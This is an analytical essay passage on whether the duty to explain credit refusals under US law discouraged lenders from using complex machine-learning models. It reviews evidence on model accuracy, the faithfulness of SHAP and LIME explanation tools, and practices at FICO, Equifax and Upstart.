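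This is one dataset, and it probably favours simple models. Bücker and colleagues credit the scorecard's success to the simple structure of the data and to careful preparation by hand. The records also include an "external risk estimate", the most important input to their boosted trees. If this estimate already summarised the applicant's credit history, someone had combined many of the facts before the models were trained. The training set, with under 8,000 people, is also small for methods that benefit from large samples.

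The result still fits an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin 2018) opposes explaining complex models after the fact and calls for building interpretable ones from the start. Rudin holds that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often illusory. Many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple enough to follow. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, describes Rudin's proposal to bar complex models from decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless the user can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

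FICO, formerly Fair Isaac, supplied the home-equity data for a public competition in explainable machine learning, and the entries give Rudin some support. Bücker and colleagues report that the winning team searched for a compact set of rules, while another prize-winning team combined ten small regression models into one that a person could follow. The second-place team found a linear model more accurate than a random forest. But the competition rewarded explainable models, so the entrants had good reason to look for cases where a simple model was enough.

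The strongest evidence against Rudin's view is the 2026 comparison, in which TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on every dataset and CatBoost beat it on average. But the 33 methods compared did not include a scorecard with bands or an additive model with smooth curves, either of which might have closed part of the gap of 0.035 to 0.050. Baesens and colleagues themselves cite several studies in which interpretable models, including additive ones, gave up little accuracy. No additive model can capture the effects of combinations of facts, and how much of the gap comes from them is unknown for most of the comparison's datasets.

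That unknown loss matters most for the claim about credit law. The duty to give reasons can explain only the accuracy lost by leaving out combinations of characteristics, and there was no such loss on the home-equity data. A lender that used only a dozen banded characteristics may have lost further accuracy, but the duty never required that limit, since lenders can find the reasons by subtraction in any additive model.

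### The cost of forcing factors to behave

Some lenders use a complex model but add monotonic constraints, so that more late payments, for example, can never improve a score. These constraints make the model fit its training data less closely, but they could still improve predictions for new applicants if the patterns they remove appeared in that data only by chance.

The proper test is to fit the same boosted trees with and without the constraint that risk move in one direction as a variable increases, then compare their predictions on later borrowers. The home-equity study provides less direct evidence. Its scorecard came close to the best models even though Bücker and colleagues had merged some of its bands to keep risk moving in one direction. For the external risk estimate, the average predictions of the most accurate model also moved in one direction, while those of the boosted trees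 fluctuated at the extremes, where there were few borrowers and the trees may have been fitting noise. This suggests that the constraint reduces accuracy only slightly on these data, but it does not isolate the constraint's effect.

FICO's *Can unconstrained AI/ML expand access to credit?* reports that machine learning gave only minor gains in accuracy for people with too little credit history for an ordinary score, and that even these gains vanished once FICO added the constraints needed to make scores "palatable" and intuitive. The article gives no figures. FICO has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells scores based on scorecard technology and competes with newer firms that advertise machine learning.

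Even if FICO is right, its constraints go beyond what Regulation B requires, since the regulation does not require a reason to be intuitive. A lender that loses accuracy by insisting on palatable scores may be trying to satisfy its customers, its examiners or its own sense of what is reasonable.

FICO said in an earlier account of its research, *Explainable AI for Credit Scoring*, that the biggest benefit of machine learning was how quickly it produced highly predictive models. It recommended using machine learning to help experts build better scorecards. An algorithm can search thousands of possible bands and characteristics, and an analyst can then put the useful ones on a scorecard. The advice is self-serving, since FICO sells scorecards, but it fits the home-equity results, in which careful preparation let a simple model keep up.

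### New algorithms and new data

Lenders that adopt machine learning often start using new kinds of data at the same time. Suppose a lender replaces a scorecard based on credit files with boosted trees that also use bank transactions, and defaults fall by 15%. The algorithm might deserve all the credit or none of it. To find out, the lender would have to test four models:

| | Credit files only | Credit files and bank transactions |
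|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Old system | Gain from data alone |
| Boosted trees | Gain from the algorithm alone | New system |

The large comparisons give every method the same records, so they measure only the effect of changing the method. For applicants with short credit histories, changing the records may affect accuracy more. FICO points out that machine learning does not create new data, and has responded by developing scores that use other records, such as telecom payments. FICO gains from this argument, but the basic point is hard to dispute, since no algorithm can extract five years of payments from a file whose only account was opened three months ago.

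The duty to give reasons does not favour either model here, because a lender can add late phone bills to a scorecard and cite them in a notice like any other characteristic.

The two kinds of gain are harder to separate when the new data are messy. A bank account might contain thousands of transactions, which somebody has to turn into characteristics before a scorecard can use them. Bücker and colleagues expect this work to become more expensive as lenders use more outside data, which would favour algorithms that can do it automatically. Baesens and colleagues cite PRAGMA, a 2026 model from the financial company Revolut, whose reported gains come from pretraining on the firm's own transactions and customer histories. In such a case, the value of the data depends partly on the algorithm's ability to process them.

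Fang and colleagues summarise a 2022 study by Fuster and others that used machine-learning models in a simulation of the American mortgage market. The models predicted default more accurately and expanded lending overall, but they could widen interest-rate gaps between racial groups. A lender that replaced a scorecard with such a model might therefore predict repayment better but face a greater risk of a discrimination claim.

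## Can complex models give accurate and useful reasons?

A lender that replaces its scorecard with a more accurate complex model still has to tell each refused applicant why. It needs a faithful post hoc explanation, one that accurately represents how the model treated that applicant. A plausible explanation can fail this standard. If late payments caused the refusal, a letter that cites a short credit history is wrong, even if the applicant does have a short history and other lenders often count that against people.

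### A test of nine explanation tools

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested how well commercial and free software finds the reasons for a refusal. They worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, and knew of no other public, independent evaluation of such tools under American lending rules. JPMorgan Chase helped fund the study.

One study used credit bureau records of Americans who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012 to train four models to predict serious delinquency within two years. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 characteristics. Boosted trees and a larger neural network used 652, many of which were versions of the same information. The boosted trees had an AUC of 0.871 and the logistic regression 0.820, so a lender would have had good reason to want the boosted trees.

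The researchers then drew 3,000 applicants who had more than a 10% chance of default according to the boosted trees, treated them as refused, and had each of nine tools name four reasons for each refusal. Companies supplied five of the tools, and the researchers set up the other four from free software. Six used SHAP, a program that estimates Shapley values. Three used LIME, which makes small changes to an applicant's record, fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting changes in the model's output, and treats the largest weights as the explanation.

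Nobody knew the true reasons for a complex model's refusals, so Blattner and Spiess judged the tools by two indirect tests:

1. They looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named characteristics. If those four explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse the look-alike too.
2. They improved the four named characteristics and measured how far the predicted chance of default fell. It should fall further than after the same treatment of four random characteristics, or of the four most closely correlated with the named ones.

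The table gives average results for the two complex models.

| How the tool chose four reasons | Look-alikes the model accepted | Change in predicted chance of default | Refused applicants who would now pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest contributions against the applicant (4 tools) | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Four characteristics at random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

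The four SHAP tools in the first row did well on both tests and beat the correlated characteristics every time. LIME was barely better than chance, and improving the characteristics it named slightly raised the predicted risk on average.

The other two SHAP tools ranked characteristics by the size of their contribution, regardless of whether it counted for or against the applicant. The model accepted roughly a fifth of the look-alikes these tools produced. For example, if a long credit history raised someone's score by 30 points and late payments lowered it by 20, a tool that ignores direction would list the long history first among the reasons for refusal. A lender could therefore install the right software and still send out wrong reasons because of one setting. Among tools that used the same method, the choice between a company's product and free software made little difference.

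These results are encouraging but limited. The first test can pass a reason that is close to the real one but not the same. If the model relied on payments 90 days late and the tool named payments 60 days late, most look-alikes would have both problems, so the model would refuse them anyway. The comparison with correlated characteristics partly guards against this. Both tests show that some tools do better than others and better than chance, but they don't show that the four reasons were the four most important.

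The evaluation also did not translate its results into phrases an applicant could read in a notice, because the credit bureau did not let the researchers reveal the names of some characteristics. A lender whose model uses 652 characteristics must fit far more information into four phrases than one whose model uses a dozen, and this could make a faithful explanation vague or misleading.

### Why reasonable tests disagree

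On the logistic regression, the two tests ranked the tools in opposite orders. The model accepted 9% of look-alikes for the four best SHAP tools and 18% for LIME, which favours SHAP. But improving the characteristics that LIME named cut the predicted chance of default by 12 points, compared with 7 for those SHAP tools. The results probably differ because characteristics are correlated. A look-alike resembles the applicant on many related characteristics as well as the four named ones, while the second test changes only the named ones.

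In a complex model, interactions between facts can also make tests of an explanation disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives an abstract example with four facts. For a refused applicant, these might be late payments, high utilisation, a short file and recent inquiries. Together they produce a risk score of 20. Fixing late payments alone would lower it by 12, utilisation by 3, the short file by 2 and inquiries by 1. Suppose three tools each give two reasons.

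| Reasons given | Risk score if only these two problems remain | Fall in risk score if the applicant fixes both |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, high utilisation | 1 | 14 |
| High utilisation, short file | 7 | 15 |
| Short file, recent inquiries | 6 | 19 |

One reasonable test keeps only the named problems and checks whether the score stays high; utilisation and the short file do best on it. Another removes the named problems and checks how far the score falls; the short file and inquiries do best on that one. A third measures the effect of fixing each problem alone. Late payments and utilisation would rank highest on this test, but that pair does worst on the other two.

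All of these calculations are done correctly, but they disagree because the effect of each problem depends on which others are present. If the score were a simple sum of points, as on a scorecard, the same pair would do best on all three tests. A lender with a complex model therefore can't prove its reasons correct by passing one test, because the same reasons might fail another.

The paper analyses eight published tests and concludes that they check different claims. One claim is that two problems were enough to cause a refusal, and another is that the refusal would not have happened without them. An explanation that only lists the two problems could mean either, so the right test depends on the explanation's purpose.

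### Which test suits a refusal letter

The law somewhat narrows the choice of whom to compare the applicant with. An adverse action notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of accepting them, so the paper argues for a comparison with people close to the standard for approval. One of the two methods in the official commentary already does this. The paper criticizes the Shapley procedure of Nair and colleagues, which Wells Fargo later tried to patent. That procedure allows such a comparison, although their own example compared the applicant with a much stronger borrower.

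It is harder to decide how to treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a letter limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. If the bureau had misreported the applicant's utilisation, the letter would not prompt the applicant to check it, although correcting that error would help more than fixing either listed problem.

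Ranking problems by the benefit of fixing each alone would put utilisation on the list, but this rule fails when a model deducts the same penalty whether an applicant has one of two problems or both. Someone with both gains nothing by fixing only one, so the rule would leave both off the list. The paper doesn't offer a replacement.

The difficulty is smaller in practice than the two-reason example suggests. A letter giving four reasons, the usual maximum, would list all four problems, including the misreported one. The choice of rule matters most for applicants with many weaknesses of similar size. Such applicants are probably more common when a model uses hundreds of characteristics. The law requires the lender to name the principal reasons but doesn't specify how to divide a joint effect. A lender could defend either rule but would have to pick one and be ready to explain the choice.

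### Different reasons for the same applicant

Even good tools often give different reasons. For the complex models, pairs of the four best SHAP tools shared an average of only 1.8 reasons out of four, compared with 2.4 for the logistic regression. Blattner and Spiess attribute most of this disagreement to near-duplicates. For example, one tool may list 30-day mortgage delinquency where another lists 60-day delinquency. They say that most of the disagreement disappears when related characteristics are grouped.

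Their figures support this only in part. When they sorted the characteristics into 14 kinds of information, such as loan balance or age of account, agreement on the complex models rose to about 2.3 out of four. It reached 3.1 only when they sorted by type of loan. That scheme has only four categories, so two tools could easily match by chance. A letter that gave "credit card" as a reason would also hardly be specific.

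Regulation B's commentary accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of its two examples. It is unclear whether lists that share about half their reasons are similar enough. But more than a third of the reasons also differed between tools for the logistic regression, so a lender can't entirely avoid this problem by choosing a simpler model.

The reasons differ even more from one model to another. The lists that the same SHAP tool produced for the boosted trees and the large neural network shared only 30% of their reasons on average. Two lenders with identical data and similarly accurate models would therefore often give the same person different explanations. Both explanations could be faithful, because each lender must explain what its own model did, but an applicant who received both might not know which problem to work on.

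In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) tested whether explanations stay the same when a lender merely retrains its model. They trained 100 boosted-tree models on records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan from 2005, changing only the random numbers used in training. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781.

For each model, Lin and Wang added up the size of every characteristic's SHAP values across all the accounts and ranked the characteristics by the total. The credit limit came first in 96 of the 100 models and second in the other four. A two-month payment delay in the latest month came second in 93. But the ranks of characteristics in the middle were unstable. One of these characteristics, whether a customer had carried a balance in August, took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st out of 79.

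Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.98. Even with a value that high, a few of the 79 characteristics can move a lot in the rankings. The study also ranked characteristics for all customers together, while a notice must give the reasons for one refusal. A problem that few people have can rank low overall and still be the main reason for refusing someone who has it. Lin and Wang did not measure individual reasons, which could change even if the overall ranking stayed stable.

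This result seems to matter mainly when a lender retrains its model. A lender uses one version at a time, and an explanation that is right for that version remains right even if another version would have given a different one. But an applicant who fixes the listed problems and reapplies six months later may face a new version that gives more weight to something else. Lenders revise scorecards too, though fitting a logistic regression twice to the same data produces the same weights.

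### Limiting complexity or auditing it

Some of these problems would disappear if regulators allowed only models simple enough for people to inspect in full. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021), a theoretical paper with an application to consumer lending, examines when such a limit makes sense. In the paper's model, a lender chooses a formula for predicting default and a regulator oversees it. The regulator's interests differ somewhat from the lender's. For example, the regulator might care more about racial disparities. The regulator can also learn only a limited amount about a complex formula.

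The regulator can restrict the lender to formulas the regulator can fully understand, or allow complex ones and audit them with a tool that partially describes them. The restriction prevents the lender from hiding anything but reduces accuracy. The paper finds that the restriction is inefficient if the regulator's and lender's interests are not too far apart and the best formula is complex enough.

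To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a complex model is worth $10 million a year more than a simple one, but it lets the lender pursue its own interests in ways that do $4 million of harm a year. The regulator should allow the complex model. If the harm is $15 million, the regulator should require the simple model unless an audit can bring the harm below $10 million.

How useful an audit is depends on what it is designed to find. Many explanation tools aim to describe a model's average behaviour as completely as possible. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess show that this is generally the wrong aim, because such a description can leave out the feature that causes the harm. A regulator worried about racial disparities should use a tool that looks for their sources. In the study's lending data, complex models under such targeted audits did better than simple transparent ones for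 both the lender and the regulator.

The FinRegLab evaluation, which shares two of these authors, found something similar. When the researchers followed the software companies' advice and dropped the few characteristics that the tools identified as causing racial disparities, their test models became less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated searches for alternative models gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness. If Congress wanted reasons mainly as a check on discrimination, a regulator with access to the whole model now has better ways to check for it than reading refusal letters.

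Reasons can still help an auditor find problems that acceptance rates miss. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, matched people from different demographic groups who had similar finances and the same outcome. They found that models with fair outcomes could still rely on different characteristics for the two groups. They regard this as illegal disparate treatment, but that conclusion seems premature. In a complex model the weight of one fact depends on the others, so two people's reasons can differ because their records still differ in some way. The finding would justify a closer look at the model.

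Such a comparison also needs a common baseline. In one example, two people from different groups earn $60,000 and $62,000. If an auditor compares the first with their group's average of $50,000 and the second with their group's average of $55,000, income appears to help the lower earner more. If the auditor compares both with $50,000, income helps the higher earner more, as it should.

The theory does not settle the dispute over notices, because a regulator could find a model accurate and fair overall while the lender still gives a particular applicant the wrong reason. Auditing might justify letting lenders use complex models, but each applicant they refuse would still need a correct explanation.

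### Advice an applicant could follow

Blattner and Spiess also set the companies a harder task that the law does not impose. For each of the 3,000 refused applicants, the companies had to find changes, ideally no more than four, that would lead to acceptance within 12 months. The researchers told them which characteristics could change in that time and how much people's records typically changed.

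| Model | Average number of changes proposed | Applicants the model would then accept | Proposed changes outside the range seen in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| Boosted trees | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

Listing 62 changes in a letter would be impractical for any lender. One company's tool found paths to acceptance for 98% of applicants under the boosted trees, but those paths required an average of 235 changes per applicant. Results were much better for the simpler models, though many of the proposed changes were still unrealistic.

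The test somewhat exaggerates the difficulty. Paying off a credit card would change the current balance, the average balance and several measures of utilisation at once, so dozens of changed characteristics might require only a few actions. But an applicant might pay off the card with a personal loan, which would cancel part of the gain, and a model trained on past records can't predict which will happen. The 3,000 applicants also included people far above the 10% limit, for whom no realistic plan may exist under any model.

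The companies' advice often had little to do with the reasons they gave for refusing credit. For the boosted trees, the typical applicant's two lists shared one item, and 37% of applicants had lists that shared none. The logistic regression did only slightly better, with two shared items for the typical applicant and none for 34%. This supports Barocas and colleagues' distinction between justifying a decision and advising the applicant.

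Complex models are therefore worse at giving advice, but that matters less for compliance than it might seem, because Regulation B requires lenders to tell applicants what counted against them, not how to qualify next time. If Congress required lenders to give useful advice, the law would favour simple models much more strongly than it does now.

### What applicants do with the reasons

Even an accurate notice may not help the applicant. Congress expected applicants to learn from their refusals and correct mistakes in their files. Researchers would have to follow people who received notices to find out whether this happens.

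*An Empirical Analysis of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Burns, 1979) used a nationwide survey by the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center to examine credit refusals and what people believed had caused them. It suggested changes to the act and Regulation B based on the results. The survey is useful for understanding how refusals looked to consumers, but their beliefs may be mistaken, and the answers do not show whether a notice was accurate or whether anyone improved their credit because of it.

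The newer experiments do not fill this gap. Blattner and Spiess tested software, Lin and Wang compared models, and neither study showed a notice to an applicant. We can't learn from their results whether people understand a phrase such as "length of residence", whether a clearer phrase would lead more of them to find errors, or whether those who act on a notice are more likely to get their next loan.

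A lender could answer these questions fairly easily with a randomized experiment. It could send some refused applicants the standard reasons and others the same reasons with the direction and size of each factor's effect, then compare the two groups' disputes, credit files and new applications a year later. It could run the experiment with both a scorecard and a complex model. Without such evidence, we can only assume that the duty to give reasons educates applicants, and that they would lose this benefit if lenders adopted complex models.

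### Whether complexity still prevents compliance

A lender with a complex model can probably comply with the duty to give reasons. The lender must accurately name the main factors behind a refusal, and the better SHAP tools appear to find characteristics that counted against the applicant. The law does not require a unique list of reasons, a full account of the model or a route to approval, which are the hardest things to provide with a complex model.

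But compliance costs more than it does with a scorecard. The lender has to choose a tool, test it, group hundreds of overlapping characteristics into readable reasons, and repeat some of this work whenever it retrains the model. It also bears a legal risk, because there is no agreed standard for an adequate explanation. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), which drew on working groups of more than 75 specialists, reports that lenders, advocates and researchers were still debating whether post hoc explanations can adequately replace what a lender can learn from a traditional model. A large bank can spread these costs over millions of applications, but for a small lender they may exceed the savings from better predictions.

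Finding the reasons for a complex model's decisions was harder before the explanation methods LIME and SHAP appeared in 2016 and 2017. If that difficulty kept lenders on simple models, they should have begun to move away from them after 2017.

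## Which models lenders use and why they say so

Some lenders have moved to complex models. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) described examinations of credit card and car lenders that scored applicants with machine-learning models, some with more than a thousand inputs. These lenders have the same duty to give reasons as a bank that uses a points table. It is harder to establish how many other lenders use such models, partly because a single refusal can involve several models.

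### The models behind one refusal

Many lenders buy a bureau score, such as a FICO score, which summarises an applicant's credit file. They then combine it with other facts in an underwriting model of their own. Upstart, an online lending platform that uses complex models, compares its results each year with those of a "traditional" model. Upstart's *2024 Access to Credit Report* (2025) lists that model's seven inputs, which the company checked with people in the industry:

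- FICO score
- ratio of debt to income
- loan amount
- number of credit accounts
- number of inquiries
- monthly income
- age of the oldest account

A bureau score such as FICO is only one input to a lender's own model. That model could be a neural network, so the popularity of FICO scores does not show that lenders' own models are simple.

A lender that uses machine learning only to help build a scorecard can truthfully say that it uses machine learning. But it still scores applicants with the scorecard and finds its reasons for denying credit by subtracting points.

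Lenders that use traditional data also don't necessarily use old models. According to Mastercard's *State of Credit Decisioning*, 89% of lenders still use at least one traditional kind of data for consumer loans. The figure apparently comes from a March 2026 poll of 2,940 lenders in 13 countries, described in Mastercard's *Expanding access to credit through smarter insights*. A lender using boosted trees trained only on credit bureau files would count towards the 89%.

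### How many lenders use complex models

In 2023, FinRegLab found that machine-learning underwriting was concentrated among large banks and nonbank online lenders, with limited use elsewhere. Boosted trees and neural networks were two of the most common model types. Lenders were using machine-learning models to decide applications from hundreds of thousands of consumers and small businesses every week, but the models' share of the market can't be calculated without the total number of applications.

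The most recent survey figure comes from *Generative AI in Retail Lending* (Focardi, 2025), a report by the research firm Celent. Celent surveyed 106 American lenders in August 2025, and 39% said they had AI or machine learning in production. Focardi describes this as use "for loan decisioning", but the question covered use "anywhere in consumer loan origination", so a lender that used machine learning only to catch fraudulent applications could have answered yes. Celent also defined machine learning as systems that learn from data without explicit programming, which some respondents may have taken to include logistic regression.

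Both problems probably make the figure too high an estimate of how many of these lenders use complex models to decide who gets credit. But the survey focused on lenders with less than $100 billion in assets, so it largely left out the biggest banks, which FinRegLab had found to be among the main users. Even a random sample of 106 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. According to The Credit Union Connection, Zest AI, which sells machine-learning models to lenders, sponsored the survey.

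The CFPB's examinations are better evidence of what particular lenders do. The card lenders used complex models to approve applicants and to set prices. The car lenders used many inputs that are not traditional in credit scoring. However, the CFPB writes about "institutions" in the plural to protect lenders' identities, even when a finding may concern only one. The examinations therefore show that lenders use complex models for cards and car loans, but not how widely.

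Upstart is the clearest case for personal loans. Its *2025 Annual Report* says that lending through its platform grew by 86% that year, mainly because of personal loans. Its home and car lending each grew fivefold. However, Upstart is only one fast-growing company, and there is much less evidence on mortgages in general than on cards, cars and personal loans.

Small lenders often have limited choice over which models they use. FinRegLab notes that many depend on credit bureau data and outside firms' models because they lack the staff and technology to build their own. This also makes it hard for them to supervise a vendor that keeps its model secret. A community bank may keep a simple model because its supplier offers one, without comparing it with a neural network.

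### FICO's segmented scorecards

FICO still recommends scorecards for many lenders, but with several cards instead of the single card of 1958. FICO's *How to Build Credit Risk Models Using AI and Machine Learning* describes dividing borrowers into groups and giving each group its own card. Montgomery Ward did this by region in the 1970s. FICO now uses machine learning to find better groups, such as people building a credit history and people who have misused credit elsewhere.

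Separate scorecards can capture some combinations of facts that a single card misses, such as the earlier 40-point penalty for high utilisation together with a short credit file. A lender can score people with short files on one card, which deducts 40 points for high utilisation, and everyone else on a card that does not. If an algorithm has found that the combination of utilisation and late payments matters, the lender can also add it as a new characteristic.

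FICO's *Combining Machine Learning with Credit Risk Scorecards* describes building a model for home-equity loans, of which only 0.2% had defaulted. At that rate, a band of 1,000 borrowers would contain about two defaulters. If by chance it contained only one, the band would look twice as safe and gain 20 points on a scale where 20 points double the odds, while with three it would lose about 12 points.

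FICO solved this in three steps:

1. It trained a large set of decision trees, called the teacher, on the loan records.
2. It used the teacher's scores for everyone in a band, rather than the count of defaulters, to estimate the band's weight of evidence.
3. It used these estimates to build a set of scorecards, called the student.

The scorecards predicted default almost as well as the decision trees. FICO reported that these scorecards improved on an ordinary scorecard by 20% on a standard measure. The lender could use the applicant's scorecard to explain a refusal without running the trees.

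This design still captures only the combinations that the groups or the new characteristics allow for. Each added scorecard is also built from fewer past accounts, which limits how many groups a lender can use.

### Equifax's constrained neural network

Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus, sells a neural network called NeuroDecision. Chris Yasko, the head of its data science laboratory, explained the model in an interview with Conlan (2020) in *Q&A*. Characteristics can interact inside the network, but a monotonic constraint makes each one move the score in a single direction. The network produces a three-digit score and four reasons, plus a fifth for inquiries. This format fits the 2003 act's provisions on key factors.

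Equifax finds the reasons with a method called points below maximum, which lenders had long used with logistic regression. It changes one characteristic at a time, keeps the rest of the applicant's record fixed, and measures how far the score is below the highest it could reach. The characteristics with the largest gaps become the reasons.

This method compares the applicant with the best possible value instead of an average, so it is not one of the two in the official commentary. Even on a scorecard, the choice of method can change the main reason. In the earlier example with a cut-off of 125, the applicant had 15 points for utilisation, 30 for late payments, 20 for file age and 25 for inquiries. Suppose the best values earn 50, 55, 60 and 32. The gaps are then 35, 25, 40 and 7, so file age is the main reason. File age came third when the lender compared the applicant with the average for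 all applicants, and second when it used the average for those who only just passed.

Yasko used credit card balances to explain the constraint. The default rate generally rises with the total balance but falls in places. An unconstrained network would fit these dips, so some people who paid off part of their debt would see their score fall. NeuroDecision does not fit them. If the dips are noise, leaving them out does no harm, and Yasko said that constrained networks had held up better over time. But the network is less accurate if some of the dips are real.

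Equifax promises that a consumer who acts logically on a reason given for their score will always raise the score. This is more than Regulation B requires, but it doesn't guarantee approval, because the higher score can still be below the lender's cut-off.

Yasko also argued that Shapley values satisfy the law only when the model has such constraints, but Regulation B contains no such condition. Equifax held patents on its constrained network, so it stood to gain from a reading of the law that ruled out competitors' unconstrained models.

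### VantageScore and Upstart

VantageScore competes with FICO in bureau scores. FinRegLab reports that VantageScore used machine learning in its recent models and credits it with better predictions for people whose credit files had not been updated for six months. We can't tell from those results whether an algorithm calculates the score or only helped to design it. VantageScore could find the key factors the same way as for any other scorecard if the algorithm only helped with the design, but it would need a method that handles interactions if the algorithm calculates the score.

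Upstart's design is much further from a scorecard. *A Capital Calculator*, an undated article by the chip supplier NVIDIA, says that neural networks and boosted trees drive most of Upstart's gains and that its models track up to 1,600 variables. Girouard, Upstart's co-founder, has also described neural networks as among the most sophisticated models in its system. By the end of 2025, Upstart was training its models on more than 100 million repayment events.

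Upstart needs a separate method to find the reasons for its credit decisions. Hoopes, writing for Upstart, told the federal standards agency that the company uses AI systems to issue accurate adverse action notices. Upstart's *Fair lending* adds that lenders can see the top reasons for each decision on a dashboard, but neither the notices nor the dashboard lets an outsider check whether those reasons are right.

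Upstart's partner lenders can't work out the reasons for a decision themselves, so they have to trust Upstart's method or test it. Upstart also updates its model throughout the year, so the weights may change before an applicant reapplies.

Upstart's *2025 Access to Credit Report* estimates that its model could approve 41% more applicants than the seven-input model. But Upstart's model uses both a different algorithm and far more data, so the comparison cannot show how much a lender would gain from complexity alone.

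The choice of method can change the reasons given in the letter even when the total penalty is the same. Suppose an applicant loses 40 points for the combination of high credit utilisation and a short credit history, and another 30 for late payments. The table shows how many points each method assigns to each fact, compared with a record that has none of these problems.

| Method | Utilisation | File age | Late payments |
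|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scorecards for short and long files | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Points below maximum | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Shapley values | 20 | 20 | 30 |

When a lender uses file age only to choose which scorecard to apply, file age earns no points, so the applicant might never learn that a longer file would have avoided the penalty. Shapley values rank late payments first, while the other two methods rank utilisation at or near the top. A segmented scorecard is easier to check than a neural network, but the reasons drawn from it can omit a factor that a method for explaining complex models would reveal.

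### The reasons lenders give

Lenders cite explainability as one reason for their caution about AI. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), GAO, Congress's audit agency, interviewed people from four banks and other deposit-taking institutions, six industry groups and three technology providers, as well as regulators, researchers and consumer advocates. Financial institutions said they were more cautious about AI where reliability or explainability mattered a great deal, or where they were unsure how the rules applied. Some interviewees wanted regulators to clarify their expectations for adverse action notices.

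GAO warns that these interviews do not represent the whole industry. "Explainability" covers more than letters to applicants. In agency documents that GAO analysed, regulators warned that an opaque model can be harder for a bank to understand, harder for auditors to review and harder to reconcile with the law. The first two problems could arise even if the model never refused an applicant.

Some of the obstacles have nothing to do with explanation. Trade associations told GAO that smaller institutions might not be able to afford AI. Celent asked its 106 lenders which challenges and priorities were driving their spending on loan technology, and the top answer was that their loan software could not connect with outside data and decision systems. A lender with that problem might keep its scorecard even if Congress repealed the duty to give reasons.

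Celent also asked about "the biggest barriers to taking advantage of the opportunities in GenAI" (AI that produces text or images). Respondents ranked their top three from a list of ten. Security or risk concerns came first for 19%, and other priorities for 15%. A lack of clear regulatory guidance was on the list but not among the three leading barriers, and explaining refusals was not on the list. The answers are weak evidence about credit scoring, because lenders mostly use generative AI for jobs such as answering staff questions and writing reports, and a lender comfortable with a chatbot might still worry about explaining a neural network's decisions.

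Regulators have also noticed lenders' caution. In *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, said that AI in credit decisions presents "more substantial legal compliance challenges" than other uses. Those challenges would include both the ban on discrimination and the duty to give reasons, which Bowman did not separate.

### FICO's advice and Upstart's testimony

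FICO gives several reasons for preferring scorecards or constrained models. Lenders in many markets must be able to explain a score, and both customers and the regulators who review scorecards are used to them. FICO also argues that complex models tend to learn noise and then perform poorly on later borrowers, and that nobody should use a model without understanding what it has learned. Only the need to explain a score to the applicant resembles the duty under US law. If FICO is right about noise, a lender would have good reason to keep its scorecard even without the law.

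FICO's position has also changed. Both of its articles update posts from 2017, and in one FICO now says that progress in explaining and constraining AI has made the technology suitable for credit risk. FICO sells interpretable neural networks as well as scorecards, and recommends the teacher and student method to lenders that are still hesitant. It says it received a patent on explainable AI in 1998. If the patented method worked for credit scores, at least one major supplier could explain complex models long before SHAP.

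Zest AI argues the opposite and, like FICO, recommends the kind of model it sells. Its *Model Explainability* (2025) promotes Shapley-based reasons and describes certain interpretable models as "less accurate and still hard to understand without the help of computers".

In 2019, Upstart's Girouard told a House task force that the fair lending laws of the 1970s translate "very well to the AI-driven world of today". He was talking about discrimination, and meant that a lender can test a complex model by comparing its results for different groups. His testimony did not discuss the duty to give reasons, so it does not directly answer the claim that the 1970s laws kept lenders on simple models.

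Girouard also described a serious obstacle. Upstart could not know whether its model was biased until it had made loans, and that was "not a risk a large bank would have considered". Girouard asked Congress to consider giving lenders a limited way to develop and test models under relaxed rules. Upstart would have benefited from such a change, but the admission is more believable because it fits poorly with the company's praise for the existing law. It suggests that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act did discourage some lenders from trying complex models, though it did so through its ban on discrimination.

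### Compliance as a stated motive

Upstart and the lenders the CFPB examined use complex models, so the duty is not an absolute barrier to them. It may still have delayed their adoption. A lender that considered a neural network in 2005 and dropped it on legal advice would not appear in a 2025 examination of machine-learning models. One survey from 2025 also cannot show whether lenders began to switch when LIME and SHAP appeared.

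Asking lenders about their motives has a different weakness, which is that compliance is a convenient reason to give. It makes a lender sound responsible and suggests it had no choice. A manager might rather cite the law than admit that the bank's software is old or that nobody on the staff can build a better model. Vendors have a similar incentive, since a legal requirement helps them sell products that meet it. They may all be telling the truth, but we cannot learn from their answers what they would have done without the legal requirement.

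FICO's home-equity project supports the fourth link more directly than any survey answer, because it comes close to a record of an actual choice. FICO built a complex model and found that it beat the scorecard, but set it aside as "not practical for use". The stated reason was that nobody could tell a borrower, a regulator or even a risk analyst why someone had received a particular score.

Even so, of those three audiences, the law required an explanation only for applicants, through adverse action notices. A bank would probably want its own analysts to understand the model even without that requirement. The final scorecards in this project were also almost as accurate as the trees, so staying with scorecards seems to have sacrificed little.

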